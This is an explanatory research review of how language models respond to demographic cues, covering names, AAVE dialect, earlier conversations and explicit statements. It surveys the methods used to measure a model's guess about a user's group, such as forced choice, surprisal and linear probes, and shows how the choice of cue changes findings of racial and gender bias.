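# Stated and inferred identity: does a language model respond to the group a user signals or to the group it guesses?

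## What are the cue, the guess and the answer?

Demographic probing tests whether a large language model treats people differently according to their race, gender or other group. A researcher takes a request a user might plausibly make, adds something that signals the user's group, and compares the answers. The method comes from the audit study, a field experiment in which researchers send employers or landlords applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, usually by changing the name. An old weakness of audit studies is that an employer may not read the name as the researcher intended. An employer who does not recognize Nia as a Black woman's name cannot discriminate against her on that ground. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found 89 audit studies that used names to signal race, and fewer than one in five had checked which race people associate with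 those names.

A researcher can add a typically Black name to a request as a cue, and the model may still guess that the user is White. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* that a model's guess about the user's race usually predicted its answers better than the race the researchers meant to signal. Interpreting this finding requires clear definitions of the cue, the guess and the answer.

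### One request in four forms

One of their test requests comes from a user who has had unexplained weight loss for two days, asks whether to go to the doctor, and wants a bare yes or no. Tonneau and colleagues present it in four altered forms:

- A line of stored memory, of the kind chatbots keep about their users, comes before the request and gives the user's name as Tyrone.
- The request itself changes from Standard American English (SAE) into African American Vernacular English (AAVE): "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days."
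- An earlier conversation comes first, in which a real person, a Black man, asked a chatbot about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power.
- The memory line reads "User is a Black male."

A cue is anything a researcher puts into a prompt to signal the user's group. An explicit cue states the group, while an implicit cue, such as the user's name, dialect or earlier conversation, only suggests it. The no-cue baseline is the model's answer to the same request without a cue.

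The cued group is the group the researcher meant to signal. Here it is Black in all four forms, and also male in all but the dialect, which doesn't indicate gender. The inferred group, or the model's guess, is the group the model assigns to the user. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they either ask the model or estimate it from the model's internal activity. The self-reported group is the one a real person gave for themselves, for instance when researchers collected their conversations. Tyrone, who makes the weight-loss request, is invented, so he has no self-reported group. The Escalade's owner did report his group, and the researchers used it as the cued group.

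Any two of these can differ. The name Tyrone, for example, is on two of the study's three name lists. LLaMA-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, guessed "Black" for only 4.7% of the prompts with a Black name from either of those lists. The cued group was Black, but the model nearly always inferred White.

The name Jamal, which is on one of those lists, shows how the cued group can differ from the person's own. Gaddis found in New York birth records that 80% of children called Jamal had a Black mother, so a researcher who uses the name to signal a Black man would be wrong about roughly one real Jamal in five (taking the mother's race as a stand-in for what the child would later report). People err in the opposite direction from LLaMA, since more than 95% of his survey respondents took Jamal for Black when the name came with a typically Black surname. A name's cued group is a summary of the groups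 that other people with the name belong to. One of the lists that Tonneau and colleagues used is based on the race that mortgage applicants reported for themselves, as Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023) describe in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*.

A guess can also differ from the self-reported group. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) gave models the full names of about 18,000 North Carolina voters whose self-reported race is in the voter file. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a usable label for 90.7% of them and was right for 78.6% of those. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was right for 89.3% of the voters it labeled, but it labeled only half. For the rest it refused, answered "Unknown" or gave a category outside the four that counted, so in many cases there was no inferred group to compare.

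Finally, the answer need not follow any of the three groups. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, changing the cued group by swapping Black names for White ones barely changed the average answer. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered the same legal question differently depending on how hard the prompt was to read, even among prompts that led to the same guess. People who report the same group can also get very different advice. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked salary questions after real conversations and compared the groups whose recommendations differed most. The statistically significant differences averaged $342, but recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

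### Three routes from cue to answer

If the cued version of the weight-loss request gets a different answer from the uncued one, the cue could have affected the answer through two paths.

In the upper path, the model guesses the user's group and the guess changes its answer. For example, it reads "User is a Black male", infers that the user is Black, and answers differently because of that inference. When a model infers the user's background from an indirect hint, such as a name or a turn of phrase, and adapts its answer, researchers call this implicit personalization. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied it in *Reading Between the Prompts*, using conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically associated with particular groups.

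The lower path runs from the cue's wording to the answer without passing through the guess. Every cue comes with some text, which can affect the answer whoever the model thinks wrote it. Adding an earlier conversation lengthens the average prompt from 42 words to 182 or 288, depending on the collection the conversation came from. It also raises the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the school year a reader needs to have reached, by about four and a half to five years. AAVE lowers that grade by about two-thirds of a year. For OLMo2-7B, one extra grade was associated with a rise of 3.7 percentage points in "yes" answers to legal questions, with the cued group and the guess held constant. Subject matter can also affect the answer this way. In the 2026 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, LLaMA recommended higher salaries to users who had been chatting about luxury travel than to users who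 had been chatting about budgets, which can happen without the model guessing anyone's race.

The cue may also take both paths at once. Dialect is the obvious candidate, because the words that change the style of the request are also the only evidence about the speaker. Tonneau and colleagues looked at the AAVE prompts alone. On the health questions, LLaMA said "yes" about 6 percentage points more often when it had guessed that the speaker was Black than when it had guessed White, and about 10 points less often for each extra readability grade. They conclude that both paths affect the answer. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each AAVE prompt is a different question. A harder-to-read prompt may also describe a different symptom, which could account for part of the gap.

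### How Tonneau and colleagues set up their study

The base requests came from *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025), which also introduced the method of placing a real person's earlier conversation before a test question. Tonneau and colleagues varied the question, the job or the city in 501 of the paper's prompts to produce 4,440 requests for health advice, 5,000 for salary advice and 5,000 for legal advice.

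The researchers chose tasks in which race and gender should make no difference. A doctor had checked that the advice for each symptom does not depend on who has it. The salary requests give the job title, location, education and experience, and the legal requests name the place, which determines which law applies. The model may reply only with yes, no or a dollar figure. The researchers checked only whether the replies change when the cue does, not whether they are right.

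Crossing the requests with the cues produced 14.8 million prompts, very unevenly spread:

| Cue | Source | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First name | three lists of 200 names each | 8,664,000 |
| Earlier conversation | two collections, 200 conversations from each | 5,776,000 |
| Explicit statement | 23 phrasings of race, gender or nationality | 332,120 |
| Dialect | one AAVE version of each request | 14,440 |
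| None | the base requests | 14,440 |

The researchers collected answers from LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and the December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. To obtain the guess, they gave each model the cued prompts again in a separate run and told it to choose between "Black", "White" and "Unknown". They did this for every prompt with the two smaller models and for a sample of them with GPT-5.2. They limited the cued groups to Black and White, male and female, in the United States.

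### Probes, coefficients and fixed effects

A researcher can get at the guess by asking the model or by using a linear probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. The researcher collects these lists for many texts where the user's group is known, then fits a simple classifier that scores each group with a weighted sum of the numbers and picks the group with the highest score. If the classifier also works on texts it was not fitted to, the layer holds information about the group in a form that a weighted sum can extract. In their 2025 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues fitted probes to short introductions in which a user either stated a group or stated nothing, and the probes reached 100% accuracy within the first half of each model's layers. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it when it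 answers.

To compare the guess with the cued group as predictors, Tonneau and colleagues used regression, which splits the variation in the answers among several factors at once. Leaving out the terms for "Unknown" guesses and for prompts with no race cue, their equation is

$$\text{answer} = a_{\text{prompt}} + b_1(\text{guessed Black}) + b_2(\text{cued Black}) + b_3(\text{readability grade}) + \text{error}$$

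The answer is coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, or as a dollar amount. "Guessed Black" and "cued Black" are each coded as 1 or 0. Each coefficient *b* is the average difference in the answer associated with one factor when the others stay the same. On the health questions, LLaMA-3.1 had a *b*₁ of roughly 0.05, which means it answered "yes" about five percentage points more often when it guessed Black than when it guessed White, among prompts with the same cued group and readability. The coefficient for the cued group was 0.004.

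The term *a* with the subscript "prompt" stands for the prompt fixed effects. They give each base request its own starting level, so the regression compares Tyrone's weight-loss request only with other versions of the same request. Some symptoms nearly always draw a "yes" and others seldom do. Without this term, if alarming symptoms happened to be more common in the prompts that drew a guess of "Black", the difference would look like an effect of race. Fixed effects don't adjust for differences between the cues, such as the extra 200 words that an earlier conversation adds, so the equation includes readability as a separate term.

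### Two claims that sound alike

The prediction claim is that the model's guess about a user's group predicts its answers better than the cued group does. The override claim is that the guess prevails over what the user has plainly stated. For example, a user writes that she is a Black woman, something else in the conversation makes the model guess that she is White, and she gets the answer a White user would get. The override claim is much more alarming, and readers can easily infer it from a headline about models following their own guesses.

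The guess can predict a model's answers better than the cue does, even if the model never overrides a stated identity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 prompts have Black names and 1,000 have White names. The model guesses Black for 50 of the Black-named prompts and White for all the rest. It says "yes" 90% of the time when it guesses Black and 80% when it guesses White. The rate of "yes" answers then differs by ten points between the two guesses but by only half a point between the two cued groups, because the model guessed White for 950 of the 1,000 Black-named prompts. No user stated a race, and the model missed the hint in those 950 names.

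The real data are much like this. Names and earlier conversations make up more than 97% of the prompts, and LLaMA seldom guessed from either that the user was Black. Explicit statements make up about 2%. When a statement described the user as Black, LLaMA-3.1 and GPT-5.2 guessed Black more than 99% of the time, so there are almost no prompts in which the statement and the guess disagree, and only such prompts can show which one the answer follows. OLMo2-7B guessed Black for only 65.1% of those users, which gives many disagreements. But the prompts contained no competing hint that the user was White, so a failure to process the memory line explains these disagreements at least as well as a guess that overrode it. The regression also pools these cases with millions of others.

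Testing the override claim requires a different experiment, in which the user states their identity and the same conversation contains a hint that points to a different group. Neplenbroek and colleagues built such conversations for their 2025 study, and in some of them the stereotyped topics outweighed the stated identity in the model's internal activity. This supports only part of the override claim, which also requires the model's answer to follow the mistaken guess.

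## How can one find out which group a model takes a user to belong to?

Both the prediction claim and the override claim depend on measuring the model's guess. Researchers can instruct the model to classify the user, ask it questions as the user, check which group's name it assigns the highest probability, or read its internal activity with a probe. These methods often give different results for the same conversation. For example, a probe may detect "Asian" in a model's internal activity in nearly every conversation of a certain kind, even though the model never answers "Asian" when the user asks "What is my race?"

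### Instructing the model to classify the user

Tonneau and colleagues used a forced-choice question in their study, which has also appeared under the title *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They pasted each cued prompt into an instruction that described the job as "a research annotation and classification task". They told the model that most prompts in the dataset contained demographic cues and that it should treat the text as data, not as a real individual. The model had to infer the user's most likely race from phrasing, cultural references, health concerns and implied background. It could answer "Unknown" only if the text contained no meaningful demographic signal. If it was uncertain between Black and White, it was to choose the more plausible one given the language patterns of the U.S. population.

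This wording probably affects the guesses. Telling the model that most prompts contain cues encourages it to look for them, and limiting the use of "Unknown" forces guesses that it might never make in an ordinary conversation. The rule for uncertain cases probably favors "White", since most Americans are White. The prompts for the health, salary and legal questions contain none of this text.

The table gives the share of Black-cued prompts for which each model guessed "Black", averaged over the three kinds of advice. The ranges cover the different name lists and conversation collections.

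| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| AAVE | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

A model's guess depends heavily on which names are used. GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for 35.6% of the prompts with Black names from a list that includes Jadarius and Laquanda, but for only 8.6% when the names came from a list that includes Marcus, Naomi and Jackson.

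A low figure means different things for different models because their default guesses differ. When the request contained no cue, LLaMA and OLMo2 guessed "White" nearly every time, while GPT-5.2 usually chose "Unknown". LLaMA labeled White names correctly about 98% of the time, but this doesn't show that it recognized them, since it would have guessed "White" without a name. Its rare guesses of "Black" are more informative. When LLaMA guessed "Black" from a name, the name came from a list of Black names 73% to 87% of the time, depending on the source, compared with 50% for random guessing. LLaMA therefore does respond to the names, but they seldom change its default guess.

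OLMo2 never guessed "Black" from AAVE, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that a cue can change behavior with no measurable demographic inference. But OLMo2 chose "White" for practically every implicit cue, so the forced-choice test can't detect a weak inference or rule one out.

### Asking in the user's voice

In their 2025 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared four other methods on one set of simulated conversations. Each conversation begins with an introduction, such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions." In each of the six rounds that follow, the simulated user sends a message and the model replies. The messages come from templates with a slot for a food, drink, hobby or character trait, as in "I often eat miso soup, it's my favorite food."

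To fill the slots, the researchers collected 404 items associated with particular groups, about 33 per group. Most came from 141 social science articles on what different groups like or what other people think they like. The groups cover age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. For comparison, there are neutral items such as bread, water and watching movies. The 14,000 conversations divide into four kinds:

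| What the user says about their group | Topics | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | neutral | 250 |
| Nothing | stereotypical of one group | 3,000 |
| States a group | neutral | 3,250 |
| States a group | stereotypical of a different group | 7,500 |

The last kind tests the override claim. Conversations in which the user states no group show whether stereotypical topics alone lead the model to guess one.

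The researchers ran the conversations with LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They measured each model's guess after the introduction and again after one, three and six rounds. They kept the questions used to measure it out of the conversation history, so that a question about race could not affect the next round.

The results for stereotypically Asian topics show how much the methods can differ. Each cell gives the share of cases that pointed to an Asian user after six rounds, with neutral topics before the arrow and stereotypically Asian topics after it.

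| Method | Gemma 2 9B | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Indirect questions | 0% → 0.2% | 2.1% → 25.8% | 2.9% → 4.5% |
| Surprisal | 0.8% → 98.4% | 0% → 0.8% | 4.8% → 11.6% |
| Linear probe | 7.4% → 98.8% | 0% → 24.6% | 0% → 0% |

One can ask the model "What is my race?", or the same question about age, gender or socioeconomic status, but this mainly measures whether the model is willing to name a group. Across all groups and models, the answer named the stereotyped group at most 2.4% of the time. The researchers read a sample of the answers that named no group, and most were statements that the model had no access to personal data. Such answers don't show that the model has made no guess. After a user had stated their socioeconomic status and talked about neutral topics for six rounds, Gemma never named that status when asked,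 but the probe still identified it correctly 99.8% of the time.

Indirect questions get around this reluctance by asking for something that depends on the user's group. For race, one of the five requests is "Write a story about me attending a cultural festival from my culture." After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, LLaMA wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. After stereotypically Hispanic topics, 34.3% of its answers to the indirect questions named only the Hispanic group, compared with none after neutral topics.

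These percentages depend on a keyword count, which misses some of the evidence. For example, the researchers found that Gemma sometimes recommended a Lunar New Year festival to an Asian user without using the word "Asian", and that LLaMA sometimes replied to Hispanic users in Spanish. Gemma's 0.2% in the table may therefore be too low, although the missed evidence probably doesn't explain the whole gap between that figure and 98.8%.

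An indirect question can also bias the model's answer towards one group. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, found that LLaMA-3.1 almost always wrote about a woman when asked for a third-person story about the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues used a request for such a story as one of their five gender questions. This may be why, after neutral conversations, more of LLaMA's answers named only the female group (18.2%) than only the male group (7.7%). Choi and colleagues looked for requests without a strong bias of this kind to use with real conversations. They found two, a Wikipedia infobox and an obituary, and these worked only for gender and only with LLaMA-3.1 8B.

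### Surprisal

A model can avoid naming a group in its answer, but it still assigns a probability to every possible next word. Neplenbroek and colleagues inserted the sentence "I think the race of this user is" and calculated the surprisal of each group's name as the next word:

$$\text{surprisal}(\text{word}) = -\log p(\text{word} \mid \text{conversation and inserted sentence})$$

A probable word has low surprisal, so the group with the lowest surprisal counted as the model's guess. The model writes nothing, so it cannot refuse.

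The drawback is that one group always has the lowest surprisal, even if the model has inferred nothing about the user. Word frequency may also affect the result, since "black" is a common word for reasons unrelated to race. After neutral conversations, "black" had the lowest surprisal 98% of the time for Gemma and 93.6% of the time for OLMo2. Yet in the forced-choice test, OLMo2 guessed "White" for nearly every uncued request. The two tests used different requests, but neither set gave any reason to think the user was Black, so at least one of these defaults probably reflects the method more than the model's guess about the user.

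Researchers can account for a model's default guess by measuring the change from neutral to stereotypical topics. Gemma's rise from 0.8% to 98.4% for "Asian" is clear evidence that the topics affected it. The same comparison is useless for "black" in Gemma, because a figure that starts at 98% can hardly rise. It fell slightly, to 96.4%, when the topics were stereotypically Black, while the probe's figure rose from 28.1% to 87.0% on the same conversations.

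### Linear probes

A probe can return "no information" if the researchers include that category when they fit it, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did. They read the model's activity after the same inserted sentence and averaged the results over the last five layers. Besides the jump for "Asian", the probe reading of "Hispanic" rose with stereotypical topics from 0% to 89.0% for Gemma and from 0% to 53.8% for LLaMA, but only to 5.4% for OLMo2.

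What a probe detects depends on the texts used to fit it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal state of an open chat model. They fitted the probes to conversations that a language model generated when instructed to reflect particular user attributes. Neplenbroek and colleagues object that such conversations convey the group mostly through stereotypes. A probe fitted to them may learn to detect stereotypical content, in which case it can't show whether the model links that content to an identity. They fit their own probes to plain statements such as "I am an Asian woman", so a positive reading when a user talks about miso soup means that the model's internal state resembles its state after such a statement.

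Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, also fitted probes to explicit statements. They added other people to each text, such as a rich neighbor for a poor user, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "rich". They then applied the probes to messages in which users gave only a name. On Mistral's Magistral 24B model, the probe separated typically Black from typically White surnames with an AUC of 0.984. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Black surname gets a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen White one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

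This seems to contradict the forced-choice results, in which models seldom guessed "Black" from a name. The models and names were different, but the two measures could also give different results for a single model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Black" a probability of 3% after every Black surname and 1% after every White one. Every Black surname then ranks above every White one, so the AUC is 1, but the model's best guess is "White" every time. The AUC shows that the model distinguishes the names, even though the difference is too small to change its best guess, which is all that a forced choice records.

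Probes can default to one group without evidence from the user. After six rounds on neutral topics, Gemma's probe classified the user as a child in every conversation, and LLaMA's did so in 90.4% of them. Nothing in these conversations suggests a child, and the probes were trained on short introductions, which are very different from a long conversation about bread and movies. The classification may therefore be an error of the probe rather than a guess by the model.

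The LessWrong post *What gives you away* gives a small example from a replication of Chen and colleagues' gender probe. The probe gave a neutral message a score of 0.94 for male. "Dad of three" raised the score to 0.996, and "mum of three" lowered it to 0.50. The two phrases moved the score by the same amount in opposite directions on the log-odds scale that the probe uses internally. "Mum of three" lowered it only to an even chance of male because the neutral message's score was already so high.

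### Why synthetic conversations make inference look easy

In real conversations, the guess is usually much less accurate. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study with PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people who reported their own demographic groups. They gave the conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and told it to choose the user's group in each of seven categories. They compared its score with the majority baseline, which is the score from always naming the most common group.

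| Category | Kimi K2.6 | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

The scores are micro-averaged F1, which here equals the percentage of correct guesses. Kimi beat the baseline only for gender and English proficiency. It chose common groups such as "Male" and "18–34 years old" too often and never guessed that a user was 55 or older. The prompt offered no "Unknown" option, so we can't tell from the result how often Kimi had no real basis for its choice. Kimi also refused to classify 530 of the 8,011 conversations, mostly ones on controversial topics.

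The researchers then fitted probes to the internal activity of LLaMA-3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Probes on some of the later layers beat the baselines in almost every case, but only slightly. The best scores were about 0.4 for choosing among all the groups in a category and about 0.7 for choosing between two groups of equal size, where guessing would score about 0.5. These scores are macro-averaged F1, which gives rare groups the same weight as common ones, so they are not comparable with Kimi's.

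Choi and colleagues had similar difficulty with PRISM. They trained a decoder, a second language model that takes in the first model's internal activity and answers questions about the user. It identified the user's gender correctly in 61% of a filtered set of conversations, compared with 56% when they asked the first model directly.

This difference comes largely from how researchers build the templated conversations. A simulated user who is meant to seem Asian mentions six items in a row from a list of things associated with Asian people, and nothing that suggests another group. Real users ask questions like whether Coke is better than Pepsi or why cats are so cool, two examples from PRISM that Tonneau and colleagues reproduce. When a language model writes the conversations, the cues are also likely to match the stereotypes that other language models have learned from similar text.

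Filtering can make the task easier still. For their main synthetic dataset, Choi and colleagues kept only prompts to which the model had responded as if the user belonged to the intended group. This gives a decoder the clear examples it needs for training, but it removes the cases in which the model missed the cue. Success on such data is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would recognize an ordinary user's group.

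The tests on real conversations are also limited, because they score the model's guess against the user's self-reported group. A model that assumed every user was a White man would score badly and might still base its advice on that guess. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that demographic inference is unlikely to be the main reason why advice differs between conversations, partly because the models infer the user's group so poorly. Poor accuracy is good evidence that the models do not reliably recognize users' real groups and treat them accordingly, but it is much weaker evidence that wrong guesses have no effect on the advice.

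### Why a readable group may play no part in the answer

A probe can succeed even if the model makes no use of the user's group. To predict the next word, a model has to track topic, vocabulary and style, which all differ somewhat between groups. A probe fitted to users' self-reported groups will use any of these differences that improves its predictions. If younger users ask more often about job searches, the probe can identify some of them by detecting talk of jobs, whether or not the model represents the user's age.

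Some evidence suggests that a model does not always act on the information about a user that can be read from its internal activity. The post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that probes could separate four age groups in the activity of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, but that the model did poorly at acknowledging the user's age or acting on it.

Choi and colleagues inferred the model's guess from its responses to ordinary requests and called this its revealed belief. On PRISM, their decoder matched the revealed belief about gender 73% of the time, more often than it matched the user's real gender. A linear probe fitted to real gender matched the revealed belief less often than the decoder did. Revealed belief is the more relevant target for studying the model's guess, since the guess can be wrong. Because agreement with behavior is only a correlation,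 they also require a steering test, in which changing the decoded group inside the model must change its responses.

Asking a model for its guess raises a different problem, because the request may produce a guess the model would not otherwise have made. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, the model is not asked about race when it gives its advice. They acknowledge that guesses given on request may reflect the framing of the task and are not direct evidence of the model's internal representations. The 2025 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues has a milder form of this problem, because the probe reads the model's activity just after the inserted sentence has brought up the user's race. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti avoided this by reading the activity at the end of the user's own message.

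A request that states the user's group can also fail to reveal an association that affects the model's answers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that OpenAI's GPT-5 declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. When its stored memory mentioned a sport associated with men, it recommended the stereotypically male occupation in a pair 82.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a sport associated with women. Gendered hints can therefore affect a model's advice even when it declines to use a stated gender. But these figures don't establish that GPT-5 guessed the user's gender, since a taste for a particular sport could affect career advice directly. The researchers could not check this with a probe, because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to the model's internal activity.

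## Do different cues for the same group change answers in the same way?

If a model reacts to the user's group, a Black name, AAVE and the statement "User is Black" should all change its answers to the same requests in the same direction. Most audits of language models use only one kind of cue, and readers take the result to show how the model treats the group. Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different cues give the same result.

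### Comparing shifts instead of answers

The researchers calculated a cue's shift for each request by subtracting the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with that cue. Each cue has a list of several thousand shifts, and the correlation between two lists measures whether the two cues affect the same requests in the same way.

Here is an invented example with four health questions. The "No cue" column gives the percentage of "yes" answers, and the other columns give shifts in percentage points.

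| Symptom | No cue | Black name | White name | "User is Black" | AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruising | 20% | +20 | +18 | +30 | +10 |
| Weight loss | 40% | +10 | +8 | +10 | −10 |
| Tremors | 60% | 0 | −2 | +10 | +10 |
| Seizures | 90% | −10 | −12 | −10 | −10 |

The shifts for the Black name average +5, so they differ from their average by +15, +5, −5 and −15. The AAVE shifts average zero, so they need no adjustment. The Pearson correlation multiplies the two deviations for each question, adds up the products and divides by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

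$$r = \frac{(15)(10) + (5)(-10) + (-5)(10) + (-15)(-10)}{\sqrt{500 \times 400}} \approx 0.45$$

The 500 and 400 are the sums of the squared deviations for the two cues. The same calculation gives 0.95 for the Black name and the explicit statement, which mostly affect the same questions in the same way.

The White name's shifts are two points lower than the Black name's on every question, but the correlation between the two sets of shifts is exactly 1, because a constant difference doesn't affect correlation. A model could therefore tell Black users to see a doctor slightly more often on every question without changing the correlation. Finding that kind of bias requires comparing the average answers.

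### How closely the cues agree

These are the average correlations that Tonneau and colleagues found between cues for the same racial group:

| Cues compared | Correlation of shifts |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names | 0.99 |
| Two collections of earlier conversations | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other kinds of cue | about 0.7 |
| AAVE and all other cues | 0.49 |

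The 0.99 for names is weak evidence that the models react consistently to Black names in particular, because Black names and White names also correlate at about 0.99. The names change the answers in almost the same way whichever race they signal. One likely reason is that the memory line itself changes the answers, whoever it names. Explicit statements use the same kind of line, which could also account for some of their 0.84 correlation with names. The study did not test a memory line with no demographic content, which would have helped to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the group.

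Answers to the Black and White versions of the same cue correlate at 0.98 on average, while answers to different cues for the same group correlate at 0.66. The kind of cue therefore affects the pattern of answers more than the group does. Explicit statements separate the groups best, with a correlation of 0.89 between the Black and White versions. This fits with the models' guesses about the user's group, which followed explicit statements far more reliably than names or conversations.

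The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the averages include very different numbers of answers. A shift for one list of names averages the answers for 100 Black names, but an AAVE shift is based on three answers from LLaMA or OLMo2 and only one from GPT-5.2. Random variation in so few answers lowers the correlation, so the true correlation between AAVE and the other cues may be somewhat higher than 0.49.

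There are just as few uncued answers, which pushes the correlations up. Suppose GPT-5.2 would say "yes" to an uncued request half the time but happens to say "no" on its only try. The measured shift for every cue is then too high on that request, which makes the cues appear to agree. This affects all the comparisons, so the differences between the correlations are more informative than how close any of them is to 1.

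### How the choice of cue changes a finding of bias

To measure bias, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average answer for Black-cued prompts by the average for White-cued prompts, so a ratio of 1 means the averages are equal. In the invented example, the average rate of "yes" answers is 57.5% with the Black name and 55.5% with the White name, a ratio of 1.04. The average with AAVE is 52.5%, the same as without a cue, so the ratio is 1.00. An auditor would therefore report a difference between the groups when using names but not when using dialect.

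In eight of the study's nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue gave a Black/White ratio above 1 and another gave a ratio below 1, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. Comparisons of men and women also reversed in this way in eight of the nine. The table shows the lowest and highest Black/White ratios across cues.

| Task | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
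| Health | 0.983–1.025 | 1.001–1.075 | 0.993–1.077 |
| Legal | 0.950–1.000 | 0.984–1.063 | 0.959–1.024 |
| Salary | 0.994–1.015 | 0.920–1.006 | 0.999–1.018 |

Most of these ratios are within a few percent of parity, but the largest gaps could matter to a user. OLMo2's salary ratio of 0.92 for AAVE would lower a $90,000 recommendation to $82,800.

The count of eight reversals out of nine suggests larger differences than the table shows. Two cues count as a reversal if their intervals don't overlap, even when one of the ratios is indistinguishable from parity. LLaMA's legal answers count as a reversal although the highest ratio rounds to 1.000, so some cues showed a disadvantage for Black users and others showed almost nothing. GPT-5.2's legal answers are a better example of a change in direction, because one cue made "yes" about 4% less likely for Black users than for White users and another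 made it about 2% more likely.

The researchers also asked how often an audit using a single cue would reach a different conclusion from the majority of cues for the same model and task. This happened in 23 of 71 cases (32.4%) for race and in 22.6% of cases for gender. They conclude that such an audit would get the direction of the difference wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. This claim overstates the result because "parity" counted as a possible conclusion alongside "favors Black users" and "favors White users", so some of the 23 disagreements for race are between a small difference and no difference.

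The majority is also a standard skewed toward names, because three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison are lists of names, which produce almost identical results. This may partly explain why the results for names rarely differed from the majority, while those for dialect differed in six of the nine combinations.

The dialect cue also has a different comparison group. The researchers compared Black names with White names in the same memory line, so any effect of the line itself cancels out. But they compared AAVE with the uncued request in SAE, so that ratio reflects every effect of the changed wording, including effects unrelated to race.

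### Do more explicit cues produce larger differences?

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with more models and groups. They signaled gender, race or age with a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation). Their other two cues were earlier conversations, one set from real people and the other written by language models.

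They collected about 10.5 million answers from seven models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. Of the 1,666 questions, 500 came from Kearney and colleagues, whose requests Tonneau and colleagues also used. The rest asked the models to judge medical claims, decide whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly, or write about political issues.

Weeber and colleagues tested whether average answers differed between groups for each of 24 combinations of task and attribute. Explicit statements in the user's message, such as "I am Black", produced significant differences in 20 combinations, real conversations in nine, and names in the system prompt in only one. For example, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users and told them to see a doctor over ten percentage points more often, but only when the prompt stated their age. The researchers suggest that a model treats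 such a statement as a request to take the user's age or race into account, even when it is irrelevant to the question.

An audit that relies on names alone can therefore easily find no difference between groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They did not measure whether the models recognized the group behind each name, so the models may have treated the groups equally or may not have recognized them.

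The evidence suggests that explicit statements and real conversations change answers in different ways, so researchers can't estimate the effects of real conversations by scaling down those of explicit statements. In the nine combinations where real conversations produced significant differences, another cue reproduced exactly the same differences only twice, and it was a different cue each time. On the Reddit posts and the political writing, the direction for Black and White users reversed between conversations and explicit statements. But Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations per group and did not control their topics, so some of these differences may come from the particular conversations.

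The two studies agree that a finding of bias can depend on the cue, and both recommend using several. But Weeber and colleagues describe the cues as highly correlated, with coefficients from 0.91 to 0.96, well above most of the figures from Tonneau and colleagues. Much of this gap probably arises because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves rather than the shifts from a baseline. Seizures draw more "yes" answers than bruising under almost any cue, so the answers correlate even if the cues have different effects. In the invented example, the rank correlation (the measure Weeber and colleagues used) between the Black name and AAVE is 0.95 for the answers but only 0.45 for the shifts.

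Weeber and colleagues also left out dialect, the cue whose results matched the others least. They are mainly concerned that explicit statements, which users seldom make, may lead researchers to overestimate how much models adapt to ordinary users. Tonneau and colleagues focus more on the differences among implicit cues.

### Dialect and stated race

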